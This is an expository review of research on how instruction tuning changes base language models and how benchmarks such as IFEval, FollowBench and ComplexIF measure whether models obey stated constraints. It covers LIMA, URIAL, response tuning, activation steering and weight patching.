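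In further tests of a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the score by half a point, but using up to 16 times as many examples did not improve it. Small additions could still help a lot if they showed the model something new. LIMA was trained without any multi-turn conversations, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns when people chatted with it. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the training data, it failed in 1 of 46. They also found that as few as six examples could determine whether the model could write text with a complex structure. A model may therefore learn to answer in general from almost any good examples, but still need to see a particular layout before it can produce it reliably.

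### How soon answers replace continuations

The researchers picked the final version of LIMA from between the fifth and tenth pass over the data, when the model had processed 5,000 to 10,000 examples, counting repeats. In *Becoming self-instruct*, AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues (2023) found a similar number by measuring when a model in training stops continuing its prompts.

The researchers took pairs of instructions and answers from an open collection of chats and cut each pair at different points. Pieces that began where the answer began counted as answer-like, and pieces that began with the rest of the instruction or with another instruction counted as continuations. A classifier trained on these pieces was 97% accurate. They then gave various models thousands of instructions and recorded the share of answer-like responses. About half of the instructions were broken off early, such as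 "What if", and the right response to these is to ask for the rest.

| Model | Complete instructions | Broken-off instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-7B with the ending of Alpaca's prompt | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| davinci-003 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

As LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were fine-tuned, the share of their responses that were answers, measured over all instructions, rose to between 0.9 and 0.95 after about 8,000 of the roughly 410,000 available examples, then levelled off. Training still changed the models after that point. Their tendency to avoid taking sides on whether cats or dogs make better pets changed fastest around the time the share of answers was levelling off.

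GPT-2 scored 0.68 over all instructions, ahead of davinci-003 at 0.62, although it almost never followed the instructions in the Turking Test. The classifier checks only whether a response has the form of an answer, and an irrelevant or false statement can pass. AlShikh and colleagues therefore call a high score necessary but not sufficient for a model that follows instructions.

### Three examples in the prompt

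If training mostly selects a style, the base model should already predict most of the words the tuned model produces. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had Llama-2-7B-chat, Meta's tuned version of Llama-2-7B, answer 1,000 requests with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

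The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Most of the remaining tokens set the tone or structure of the answer, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". The two models mostly agreed on words that carried facts, such as the name of a dog breed. They differed most at the start of an answer and progressively less after that.

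These numbers make the two models look more alike than they are in use. The base model is always continuing an answer that the tuned model began, and on its own it might never have written the first word. The count also gives every token the same weight, although a single token can determine whether an answer keeps to a limit of three steps. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the other moves to change could be very complicated.

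Lin and colleagues used their finding to replace training with a prompt. Their method, URIAL, precedes each request with 1,011 tokens of text, which describe a helpful and honest assistant and give three example requests with answers. Askell and colleagues had used 14 conversations for the same purpose. The example answers copy ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, numbered points where they suit the question, and a closing summary. Language models scored the resulting responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. The table shows the averages.

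| Base model | Request in a simple template | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For the two stronger base models, the prompt did slightly better than the official tuning. Much of this result comes from the style of the example answers, since examples in a plain style raised Llama-2-7B only to 3.18. Two of the six qualities, depth and engagement, directly reward the style shown in the examples, and none measures whether a response kept to a word limit. Lin and colleagues add that a model may still need training for code, mathematics and work as an agent.

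### Training on answers without instructions

LIMA and URIAL both show the model instructions together with their answers. Hewitt and colleagues removed the instructions and called the method response tuning. They kept the chat template and 1,030 answers from LIMA but left the user's turn blank, so the usual loss of −log p(answer | instruction) became −log p(answer | empty string). They first ran this as an extreme case of poor instructions and expected it to produce nonsense.

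Instead, the model answered requests. Against a Llama-2-7B trained on the same examples with the instructions in place, it won 43.3% of comparisons, where the base model had won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B, an open base model, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. Both results fall somewhat short of an even 50%, so the instructions did add something, but much less than the answers did. (Llama-2's pretraining text may have contained instructions with answers. OLMo's developers had not included any on purpose.)

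Information about the instructions could still have reached the model in two obvious ways. First, the template labels the turns "user" and "assistant", and a base model may have learned from pretraining what an assistant does. Hewitt and colleagues therefore replaced the labels with the letters A and B and trained both models again. The model trained on answers still won 41.8% of comparisons. Second, 99 of the answers began by rephrasing the request, which would show the model something like an instruction followed by its answer. After GPT-4 rewrote those openings, OLMo won 43.3%, almost the same as before.

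The more likely explanation is that the base model already matches answers to instructions. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by drawing two instructions at random from Alpaca's data, each with its own answer. A model passes if it satisfies

p(answer | instruction) > p(answer′ | instruction)

where answer′ belongs to the other instruction. Guessing would pass half the time. The base version of Llama-2-7B passed 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo the two were practically equal, at 74.5% and 74.3%.

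A model can pass this test without answering a request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the tiramisu request a base model gives a certain tiramisu recipe a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, a letter to a landlord 10⁻⁷⁵, and another request for a recipe 10⁻²⁰. It ranks the recipe far above the letter but still writes another request. Training on answers alone raises the probability of both recipes and letters until they are more likely than another request. The recipe remains more likely than the letter because it already was in the base model.

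### Training on a single task

Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether a model only needs to learn what good answers look like. They trained each model on 374 to 1,000 examples of a single narrow task, with answers that would be wrong for nearly every other request. They then compared each one against the same instruction-tuned model.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B, % won | OLMo-7B, % won |
|---|---|---|
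| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems written to a title | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

All of these except chess produced a model that answers general requests, though clearly worse than one trained on varied examples. Asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems wrote ordinary prose, and the model trained on recipes started with a hyphen, as its recipes did, and then listed states. The mathematics model kept to the style of its training data when a request resembled a mathematics problem. Its answers to most other requests showed that training mainly by ending with four hash signs and a number. The chess model answered almost every request, including the one about the states, with the moves of a game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this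 is because nearly all chess games begin in the same few ways.

Training on one task can therefore unintentionally turn a base model into a general assistant. A company that trains a model only to write poems should test it for safety as it would a chatbot. The experiment also shows that a constraint can carry over weakly. Every training answer in the poetry set was a poem, but the model did not learn to respond to everything with a poem.

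### Three rules instead of training

So many kinds of training have this effect that the necessary change may be simple. To show that a simple change can be enough, Hewitt and colleagues wrote one by hand, in about 20 lines of Python, and left the base model's parameters as they were. At each step, the program multiplies two probabilities:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) is the sum of the products over all tokens. Dividing by Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. The rules give every token a score, and p_rules is proportional to e raised to that score. A score of 0 leaves a token's weight unchanged, and a score of −5 divides it by about 148.

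One rule gives the end-of-sequence token a score of 15 × n / 250 after n tokens of the response. Another gives fixed scores to 15 tokens at every position. It makes pieces of the template less likely, because the base model tends to repeat them, along with words such as "I" and "should", which often begin a refusal or a hedge. It makes line breaks, list marks and the exclamation mark slightly more likely. The third rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token already in the response, because base models often write one reasonable sentence and then variations on it.

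The table works through one step, 50 tokens into a response, for an invented case with only three possible tokens.

| Next token | Base probability | Score | Multiplied by | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (end of sequence) | 0.05 | +3 | 20.1 | 0.74 |
| I | 0.60 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Dust | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 0.26 |

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, slightly more than after training on mathematics. Its win rate fell to 10.4% without the end-of-sequence rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 16.3% without the fixed scores. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that training on a single task teaches a model these particular rules. They see the result as proof that a simple change can work, but concede that only one of the three sample answers they print is really good.

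None of the rules depends on the instruction, so the connection between a question about kickball and an explanation of kickball must come from the base model. This also means the rules cannot help the model obey a constraint. For example, after 50 tokens they make stopping 20 times as likely relative to an unaffected word, whether a recipe has two or five steps by then.

### What the win rates leave out

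These comparisons use open-ended requests and a fairly weak opponent, a 2023 model trained on about a thousand examples. If a user asks for three steps and both models write five, the judge still has to pick a winner, so each model could win half the time without ever obeying the constraint. A win rate of 43.3% shows that a model answers about as well as its opponent, but it gives almost no information about how often either keeps to a limit.

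Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, show how much a judge's preferences can differ from correctness. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They then gave both copies new GSM8K problems and had GPT-4o choose the better response, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper.

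| Measure | Trained on LIMA | Trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |

As a judge, GPT-4o almost always preferred the model that got 85% of the problems wrong, apparently because that model's answers read more like a chatbot's. Its preference did agree with accuracy on questions that need several facts.

The main finding concerns the amount of data. Raghavendra and colleagues trained models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing sets of examples and tested them on mathematics, code, questions with several steps, and IFEval's verifiable constraints. Scores rose roughly as a power law,

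P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D the number of examples and b a constant fitted to each case. If b were 5, to take an invented value, doubling the data would multiply the score by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15. Such a curve can't continue forever, because no score exceeds 100%, but the researchers found no early plateau like the one in LIMA's helpfulness ratings. The fit was less regular for instruction following than for the other tasks.

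They also had GPT-4o sort the mistakes of models trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. Formatting mistakes dropped quickly and hardly changed after 100 examples, as expected under LIMA's hypothesis. Reasoning mistakes kept falling as the data grew, which contradicts the claim that a few examples are enough for everything. This is weaker evidence against the claim that capabilities come from pretraining because, as Raghavendra and colleagues mention, the extra examples may have taught the model to apply skills it already had.

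### The hypothesis as the length of a program

Part of the disagreement comes from words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", which the LIMA paper does not define. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

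C(T_δ | θ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target on the task when it can use the model. C(T_δ) is the same quantity for programs without access to the model. The restated hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small. Hewitt and colleagues' rules are an example of a program that uses the model, and they are very short but score low.

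Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs from prompts, from training examples and from small sets of added parameters, and counted the stored data as part of the length. The programs store text compressed using the model's own predictions. A token that the model gives probability p then takes −log₂ p bits, which is the next-token loss in bits. If the tokens in LIMA's examples had a typical probability of 0.25, each would take 2 bits, and the set would fit into about 190 kilobytes.

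A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, let the base version of Olmo 3 32B solve 72.2% of GSM8K problems, while none of the untouched base models in the study solved more than 29.6%. Obeying constraints took more than solving these problems did. The table gives the best IFEval scores the researchers reached with programs of any length, starting from different stages of training.

| Model | Random parameters | After pretraining | After post-training |
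|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 26.6% | 68.5% | not stated |
| SmolLM3 3B | not stated | 49.6% | 70.5% |

Even a network with random parameters could reach 26.6%, presumably because meaningless text can satisfy a rule such as "do not use commas". Pretraining made much higher scores possible, but only with long programs. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 25 million bits (3 megabytes) to reach its best score on IFEval, five times as long as for its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. On this account, post-training raises the best score somewhat, but mainly shortens the program needed to reach a good one.

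This version of the hypothesis is compatible with the power law of Raghavendra and colleagues, since a higher target may always require a longer program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be for the change to count as superficial. Three megabytes is tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining, but it is about 16 times the estimate for LIMA's whole set of examples.

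Another problem with comparing the two models before and after post-training is that their developers included training data for IFEval's kinds of constraint in post-training, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out. The short programs may therefore work because the models were trained on these particular constraints, and the IFEval results can't show how much post-training helps with constraints it did not cover.

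## What instruction training changes inside the model

A short program can be enough to make a base model answer well, but the program's length doesn't show where post-training changes the network. To find out, researchers compare a base model with its tuned version on the same text. Activations are the numbers the network computes at each token as the text passes through its layers, whereas its parameters stay the same for every text. Each layer contains many attention heads and a feed-forward network. At each token, every attention head separately draws information from earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others, while the feed-forward network processes each token on its own.

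### How much the instruction affects the answer

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, measured how much each token of a prompt affects each token of the answer. In principle, this means deleting a prompt token and recording how far the probability of an answer token falls:

I(n, m) = p(yₘ | all earlier text) − p(yₘ | the same text without xₙ)

Here xₙ is a prompt token and yₘ is an answer token. Deleting every token in turn would take too long, so the researchers estimated the drop from the model's gradients. For each answer token, they rescaled the results so that the most influential prompt token scored 10, and set scores of 7 or below to zero. They then combined each prompt token's scores into one number that is higher when the token influences more of the answer. Before a final normalisation, a token that affects 16 answer tokens equally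 gets 16 / 16^(1/4) = 8, and one that affects a single answer token gets 1.

They compared LLaMA with Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. They marked the instruction in each prompt by hand and judged whether the response followed it, ignoring factual mistakes. The table gives the average score of the instruction words.

| Prompts from | Vicuna, instruction followed | Vicuna, not followed | Vicuna, all responses | LLaMA, all responses |
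|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

The differences all go the same way, but they are modest compared with the variation between responses (standard deviation about 0.5). They also don't show what causes a model to follow an instruction. In one example, the prompt asked for the tone of an email, and both models began by repeating the email. Vicuna then described the tone, but LLaMA did not. When a model copies an email, the instruction has little influence on the words it writes, so LLaMA's lower scores may only reflect that it often fails to answer.

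Wu and colleagues also listed the pairs of words that each attention head's parameters link most strongly, and looked for 45 verbs common in instructions, such as "write" and "classify". After instruction training, some heads had more or fewer pairs containing a given verb. In the lowest eight of LLaMA's 32 layers, an average of 66% of these heads had gained pairs for instruction verbs, compared with 50% for ordinary verbs. The figures for Mistral-7B were 69% and 53%. In higher layers, the differences were not statistically significant for either model.

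### Early and late layers

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, measured how attention changes when an instruction comes before a sentence. They gave LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna sentences from science articles, first alone and then after "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:". They compared attention only among the words of the sentence, which were the same each time. To judge whether a difference was large, they compared it with the difference between two releases of Vicuna that had the same training data.

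Instruction tuning hardly changed attention on plain sentences. Only the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna differed from its base model, LLaMA, by more than the two Vicuna releases differed from each other. Adding an instruction before the sentence changed attention in all the models, including LLaMA, especially in the early layers. The effect shrank in the deep layers of LLaMA but grew in those of Alpaca and Vicuna. This growth did not occur when five random words, "Cigarette first steel convenience champion", replaced the instruction.

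LLaMA therefore already processes a sentence differently after an instruction, but the difference shrinks toward the layers that determine the next token. Gao and colleagues averaged attention over all heads in a layer, so large changes in a few heads could have gone unnoticed. A change in attention also doesn't show whether the model goes on to translate the sentence.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compares activations in Google's base model Gemma-2-9B and its tuned version. Two networks may arrange the same information differently, so their activations can't be compared number by number. Instead, for each of 2,048 web texts, they recorded each layer's activations at the last token and found the ten other texts with the most similar activations. If a layer of the base model and a layer of the tuned model share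 seven of those ten, their similarity for that text is 0.7. Choosing the ten at random would give about 0.005.

On web text, the two versions of Gemma were similar at corresponding depths throughout the network. On IFEval prompts, which test verifiable constraints, their late layers were much less similar. Wolfram and Schein suggest that early layers do work that every text needs, such as basic grammar, while tuning targets the functions of later layers. They add that Google might have trained only the late layers.

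A simpler explanation is that late layers are close to the output. At the end of a news article, both models probably predict similar next words. At the end of a request, the tuned model is about to begin an answer, while the base model may be about to continue the request. The late activations would then differ because the predicted words differ. Activations in a late layer depend on all the layers before it, so this comparison can't show which parameters are responsible. It also wouldn't detect a change that rotates all activations in the same way, since their nearest neighbours would stay the same.

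### Whether tuning builds a new circuit

A circuit is a small set of heads and connections that produces a particular behaviour. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether tuning creates a new circuit or changes how strongly an existing one acts. It studies knowledge conflicts, in which the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. One prompt was "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The model can continue with "basketball" from the prompt or "soccer" from its training.

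The researchers ranked heads by how much a small change in a head's output shifts the model between the two answers. They also ranked the connections between parts of the network. To test causation, they replaced the outputs of the five heads that most favoured the prompt with average values and recounted how often the model repeated the false statement.

| Measure | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
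|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the false statement, base model | 67.5% | 64.5% | 87.0% |
| Repeats the false statement, tuned model | 26.3% | 22.0% | 36.9% |
| Top 10 heads that base and tuned models share | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Top 50 connections that they share | 38 | 28 | 35 |
| Effect of disabling five heads, base model | −31 points | −41 points | −83 points |
| Effect of disabling five heads, tuned model | −10 points | −12 points | −34 points |

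Disabling random heads from the same half of the network changed the rate by an average of three points or less. The effects are smaller in the tuned models partly because these models seldom repeated the false statement even before any heads were disabled. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning keeps the circuit and adjusts the strength of its heads. The evidence that tuning keeps the heads is good, but only 28 of Qwen's 50 strongest connections remained after tuning, so its connections may have changed more than its heads.

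The result is harder to apply to instruction following. The Messi prompt contains no request, and the researchers didn't use a chat template, so the tuned models received plain text to continue. A tuned model could keep its old circuit for plain text and use a different one after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The models were also small, and every answer had to be a single token.

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compares the 20 heads that best carry a task when the prompt describes it with the 20 that best carry it when the prompt gives solved examples. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama models, the two lists shared seven heads both before and after post-training. In the base models, the heads that served only instructions were several layers deeper, on average, than the heads for examples, but in the tuned models the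 two groups were at almost the same depth. Tuning may therefore change which heads handle an instruction even if it leaves other circuits in place.

### Repeated words

Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, argue that post-training changes how models process text more broadly. They asked seven base models and eight tuned models to classify nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun came up four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other nouns in between, and the earlier answers stayed in the prompt. They measured priming, the change in the model's preference for the correct answer since the noun first appeared:

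priming = [log p(correct) − log p(incorrect)] at the repetition − the same difference at the first appearance

By the fourth appearance, the log-odds of the correct answer had risen by 5.0 to 6.9 in the base models, multiplying the odds by roughly 150 to 1,000. The number of nouns in between made no difference in these models. Most tuned models gained less, and in two, repetition reduced the preference for the correct answer. In six of the eight tuned models, the benefit shrank as the number of nouns in between grew, although only five of these results remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

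Ren and Wang describe this as a shift from automatic to controlled processing, terms from the psychology of human attention. A more modest explanation is that base models copy patterns in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers with dots, the base models kept only about 15% of the benefit, so most of it came from seeing those answers. Copying explains the tuned models less well. Seven of the eight did worse on repeated nouns once the answers were gone. In this experiment, post-training evidently changed more than the style of the output, but the results don't show that the change helps a model follow instructions.

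### Adding a constraint to the activations

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, changed activations and recorded what the model then wrote. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in a constraint, such as a request for facts about a footballer with and without the condition that the output be valid JSON. They recorded the activations x and x⁺ at the last token of the two prompts, averaged the difference over many pairs, and scaled it to length 1:

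v = average of (x⁺ − x)  and  u = v / ‖v‖

The vector u is a direction in activation space that corresponds to the constraint. While the model writes, a program adds c × u to its activations in one layer at every token, without changing the parameters. For format constraints, the researchers chose c so that the activations' value along u matched the typical value for prompts with the constraint. If the typical value is 12 and a new prompt's value is 4, c is 8.

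The tests covered four tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters. Without a written constraint, the models met the format conditions about 10% of the time by accident and about 30% of the time with steering. With the constraint written in the prompt, they met it 60 to 90% of the time, and steering notably improved two of the four further. A single vector for brevity worked at different strengths. In one example, a film plot shrank from 324 words without steering to 81 at strength 20 and 23 at strength 40. The vector also helped when the prompt set a limit of one to five sentences.

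The method worked less well for conditions that vary from prompt to prompt. A vector averaged over many requests to end with a particular sentence can't specify which sentence. The vector for leaving out a word made that word more likely, apparently because it encoded which word the instruction mentioned but not that the word was forbidden. The researchers solved this by computing a vector for including the word and subtracting it.

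Steering slightly lowered the quality of most models' responses and sometimes produced repetition or nonsense. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) attributes such problems to a fixed steering strength, so its method adjusts the strength at each step.

Stolfo and colleagues then computed vectors on the tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and added them to the base versions. The base models met more format constraints, whether or not the prompt stated them. For the smaller model, these vectors worked better than ones computed on the base model. For the larger model, the tuned version's brevity vector also shortened the base version's output.

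A base model can therefore use a signal that its tuned version produces, which would be unlikely if tuning had built an entirely new mechanism for layout and length. But the vector supplies the signal that the tuned model forms when it reads the constraint, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model can form an equally good signal from the words alone.

### Which weights carry the change

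To find where training put this ability, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, moved parameters from a tuned model into its base model. They first computed an instruction vector on the tuned model, much as in steering. They then replaced the parameters of one attention head, or of one neuron in a feed-forward network, and measured how much closer the base model's activations came to that vector:

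share recovered = (s_patched − s_base) / (s_tuned − s_base)

Here s is the similarity between a model's activations and the vector. Suppose s is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.3 after replacing one head. That head then recovers (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2), or a fifth of the difference. There are too many neurons to replace one at a time, so the researchers estimated each neuron's effect from gradients.

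They found that parameters in early layers help form the signal, heads in the middle layers collect it and pass it on, and later parts turn it into output. This would reconcile several of the earlier comparisons, because tuning could change how heads in low layers link instruction verbs to other words even though the resulting difference in activations is most visible near the output.

The method is limited because it measures recovery of an internal signal defined by the tuned model. A head that moves the base model toward the vector doesn't necessarily make that model obey more constraints. Testing one part at a time can also miss parts that only work together.

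### Existing ability or new ability

For simple formats and length, these experiments support the view that tuning mostly gets a model to routinely use an ability it already has, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. The base model could already write a short answer or a JSON object, and tuning improved the connection between reading the request and producing that kind of text. LLaMA's early layers already responded to instructions, so tuning probably strengthened this connection rather than creating it.

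The support is weaker for constraints that require a model to keep track of its own output. A vector for brevity can shorten a tiramisu recipe from six steps to three, but the model may not have counted the steps. None of these comparisons isolates a mechanism for counting steps or for checking several conditions at once, so tuning could still add something new for these tasks.

The comparisons also depend on the base model's pretraining data. If that data included instructions with answers, as Liu and colleagues suspect for Qwen2.5, a circuit found in the base model may have come from those examples. Tuning would still be strengthening an existing circuit, but the comparison would not show that ordinary web text was enough to create it.

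## 2023 to 2026: testing whether models obey stated constraints

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier evaluations mostly had people or strong models rate an answer's overall quality, such as its relevance and depth, without checking the constraints in the instruction. Since 2023, researchers have therefore built benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts with a scoring method) that ask a separate yes-or-no question about each constraint. These tests can show, for example, that a fluent and accurate answer was 50 words too long.

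### IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) limits its benchmark, IFEval, to verifiable constraints. Each of the 541 prompts contains one or more constraints drawn from 25 types, including word counts, required and forbidden words, answers in JSON or in capital letters, and a ban on commas. The researchers first added one to three random constraints to a simple request. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and edited every prompt by hand.

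One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests the name, location and year, and ends with "Use less than 487 words." The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. The check only tests whether the response has fewer than 487 words. It doesn't test whether Gamgee built the rink, or even whether the response contains a year, so a short response on an unrelated subject would also pass. This problem became more serious when developers started to train models on such checks.

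IFEval has a strict and a loose score. Let f(r, c) be 1 if response r meets constraint c, and 0 otherwise. The strict score uses f directly, while the loose score is

loose(r, c) = maxₜ f(Tₜ(r), c)

where T₁ to T₈ produce eight versions of the response. One version is the original, and the others remove the asterisks used for bold and italics, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. Suppose an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold. The strict check fails because of the asterisks, but the loose check passes. The loose check can also be too generous. If the limit is 400 words and the response has 405, eight of them in an opening line such as "Sure, here is the email you asked for", the version without that line passes.

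| Model tested in 2023 | All constraints in the prompt met, strict | All met, loose | Single constraints met, strict | Single constraints met, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 47.0% | 55.8% | 59.1% |

Small models improved quickly after that. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives an average of 48.5% across the four scores for a model with 7 billion parameters. PaLM 2 S averages 51.2% on the same scores. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, a model of the same size from later in 2024. By 2026, frontier models scored close to 100%, according to *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

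IFEval can no longer rank strong models because they all get nearly perfect scores. Some of the rise in scores probably comes from training models on IFEval's own 25 constraint types, as was done with Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. IFBench (2025) therefore tests 58 new types.

### Constraints that need a judge

FollowBench includes constraints that no short program can check, such as whether a reply sounds like Shakespeare or suits a parent who works from home. It has 820 instructions and adds constraints one at a time, up to five. For example, "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, and then for five Chinese films released before 1990. Programs check the tasks with definite answers, and GPT-4 judges the open-ended ones, which make up nearly half of the set. GPT-4 receives the whole series of instructions so that it can identify which constraint each step added.

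Jiang and colleagues report two rates, called here the all-met rate and the per-constraint rate:

all-met rate = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

per-constraint rate = (1/(m × n)) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

Here m is the number of instructions, n is the number of constraints in each, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if the response to instruction i meets constraint j. If one response meets all three of its constraints and another meets two of three, the per-constraint rate is 5/6, or 83%, but the all-met rate is 50%. All 13 models in the study did much worse as the number of constraints grew. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did better than every open model, but on average they passed only about three levels in a row before failing one.

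*InFoBench* (2024) also breaks requests into separate requirements and reports the share that a response meets. It has 500 instructions and 2,250 yes-or-no questions, an average of 4.5 per instruction, according to *TOWER* (2024), which reuses them. GPT-4 met about 89% of the requirements, a figure quoted in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026). If the failures were independent, GPT-4 would meet all the requirements of a typical instruction only 59% of the time (0.89^4.5).

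### ComplexIF

In most of these tests, all the constraints are in one message. But a real user might ask for a recipe, set a word limit two messages later, then ask for a version without eggs and expect the word limit to hold. ComplexIF tests this with conversations whose earlier assistant replies are already written, so the tested model writes only the final response. The model passes if this response meets every constraint in the conversation.

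| | Verifiable part | Rubric part |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,245 | 1,471 |
| Constraints per task | 1 to 3 | 1 to 20, median 6 |
| User messages per task | 4 to 10 | 1 to 10 |
| Example of a constraint | Use each keyword a given number of times | Keep the persona of a tour guide |
| Who or what checks it | A program | Language models, and programs for some items |

For the verifiable part, Xu and colleagues took requests from older benchmarks, removed any demands about form, and drew new constraints from IFBench. A language model worked these constraints into the user's messages, and a program discarded any task in which the rewriting had changed a number or a quoted phrase. Then a strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, wrote up to eight final responses for each task, and the researchers kept the task only if at least one response met every constraint. The remaining tasks are therefore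 possible, but the strong model may have failed some of them in seven of eight attempts.

Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the verifiable part, meeting every constraint on 48.4% of tasks, compared with an average of 25.1% across all models. On average, models met only 37.5% of individual constraints, many of which require very precise control, such as putting a keyword at an exact position. The open models that Xu and colleagues also ran on IFBench scored about half as high on ComplexIF and ranked in roughly the same order.

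Reasoning, meaning text that a model writes to work through a task before its answer, improved scores more than model size did. It raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% and Qwen3.5 9B from 16.0% to 28.0%, while going from 4 to 27 billion parameters without reasoning added only about seven points. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around the constraints and check them before it answers. But it also increased the Qwen models' output from about 700 tokens per response to more than 5,000. The main ranking is hard to interpret because the commercial models ran with reasoning on and most of the open ones with it off.

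Conversation length had no detectable effect between four and ten user messages. Models met constraints from the first message as often as those from the last. They seem to keep track of the constraints in conversations of this length but fail to satisfy them all in one response. Length may matter in longer conversations, since Xu and colleagues cite another 2026 benchmark, SEQUOR, which found that accuracy falls over 50 turns.

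Models scored much higher on the rubric part. They met 90.6% of its items on average, and met every item in a task between 53.0% and 76.5% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, but it had also written the tasks, supplied the responses used to decide which tasks to keep, and served as one of three judges. Averaging over the judges reduces any bias in the grading, but Claude Opus 4.6 still has an advantage because the test includes only tasks it can solve.

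### The arithmetic of several constraints

On the verifiable part, responses met every constraint an average of 33.4% of the time for tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The share of individual constraints met stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%. Adding constraints gave the model more chances to fail but did not make each one harder to meet.

If failures were independent, a model that meets one constraint with probability p would meet three with probability p³. The best single-constraint rate among the Claude and open models was about 41%, which would give a three-constraint rate of 0.41³, or 7%. These models actually met three constraints about a third as often as they met one, so a model at 41% would get about 14%. The two Gemini models met three about half as often as one.

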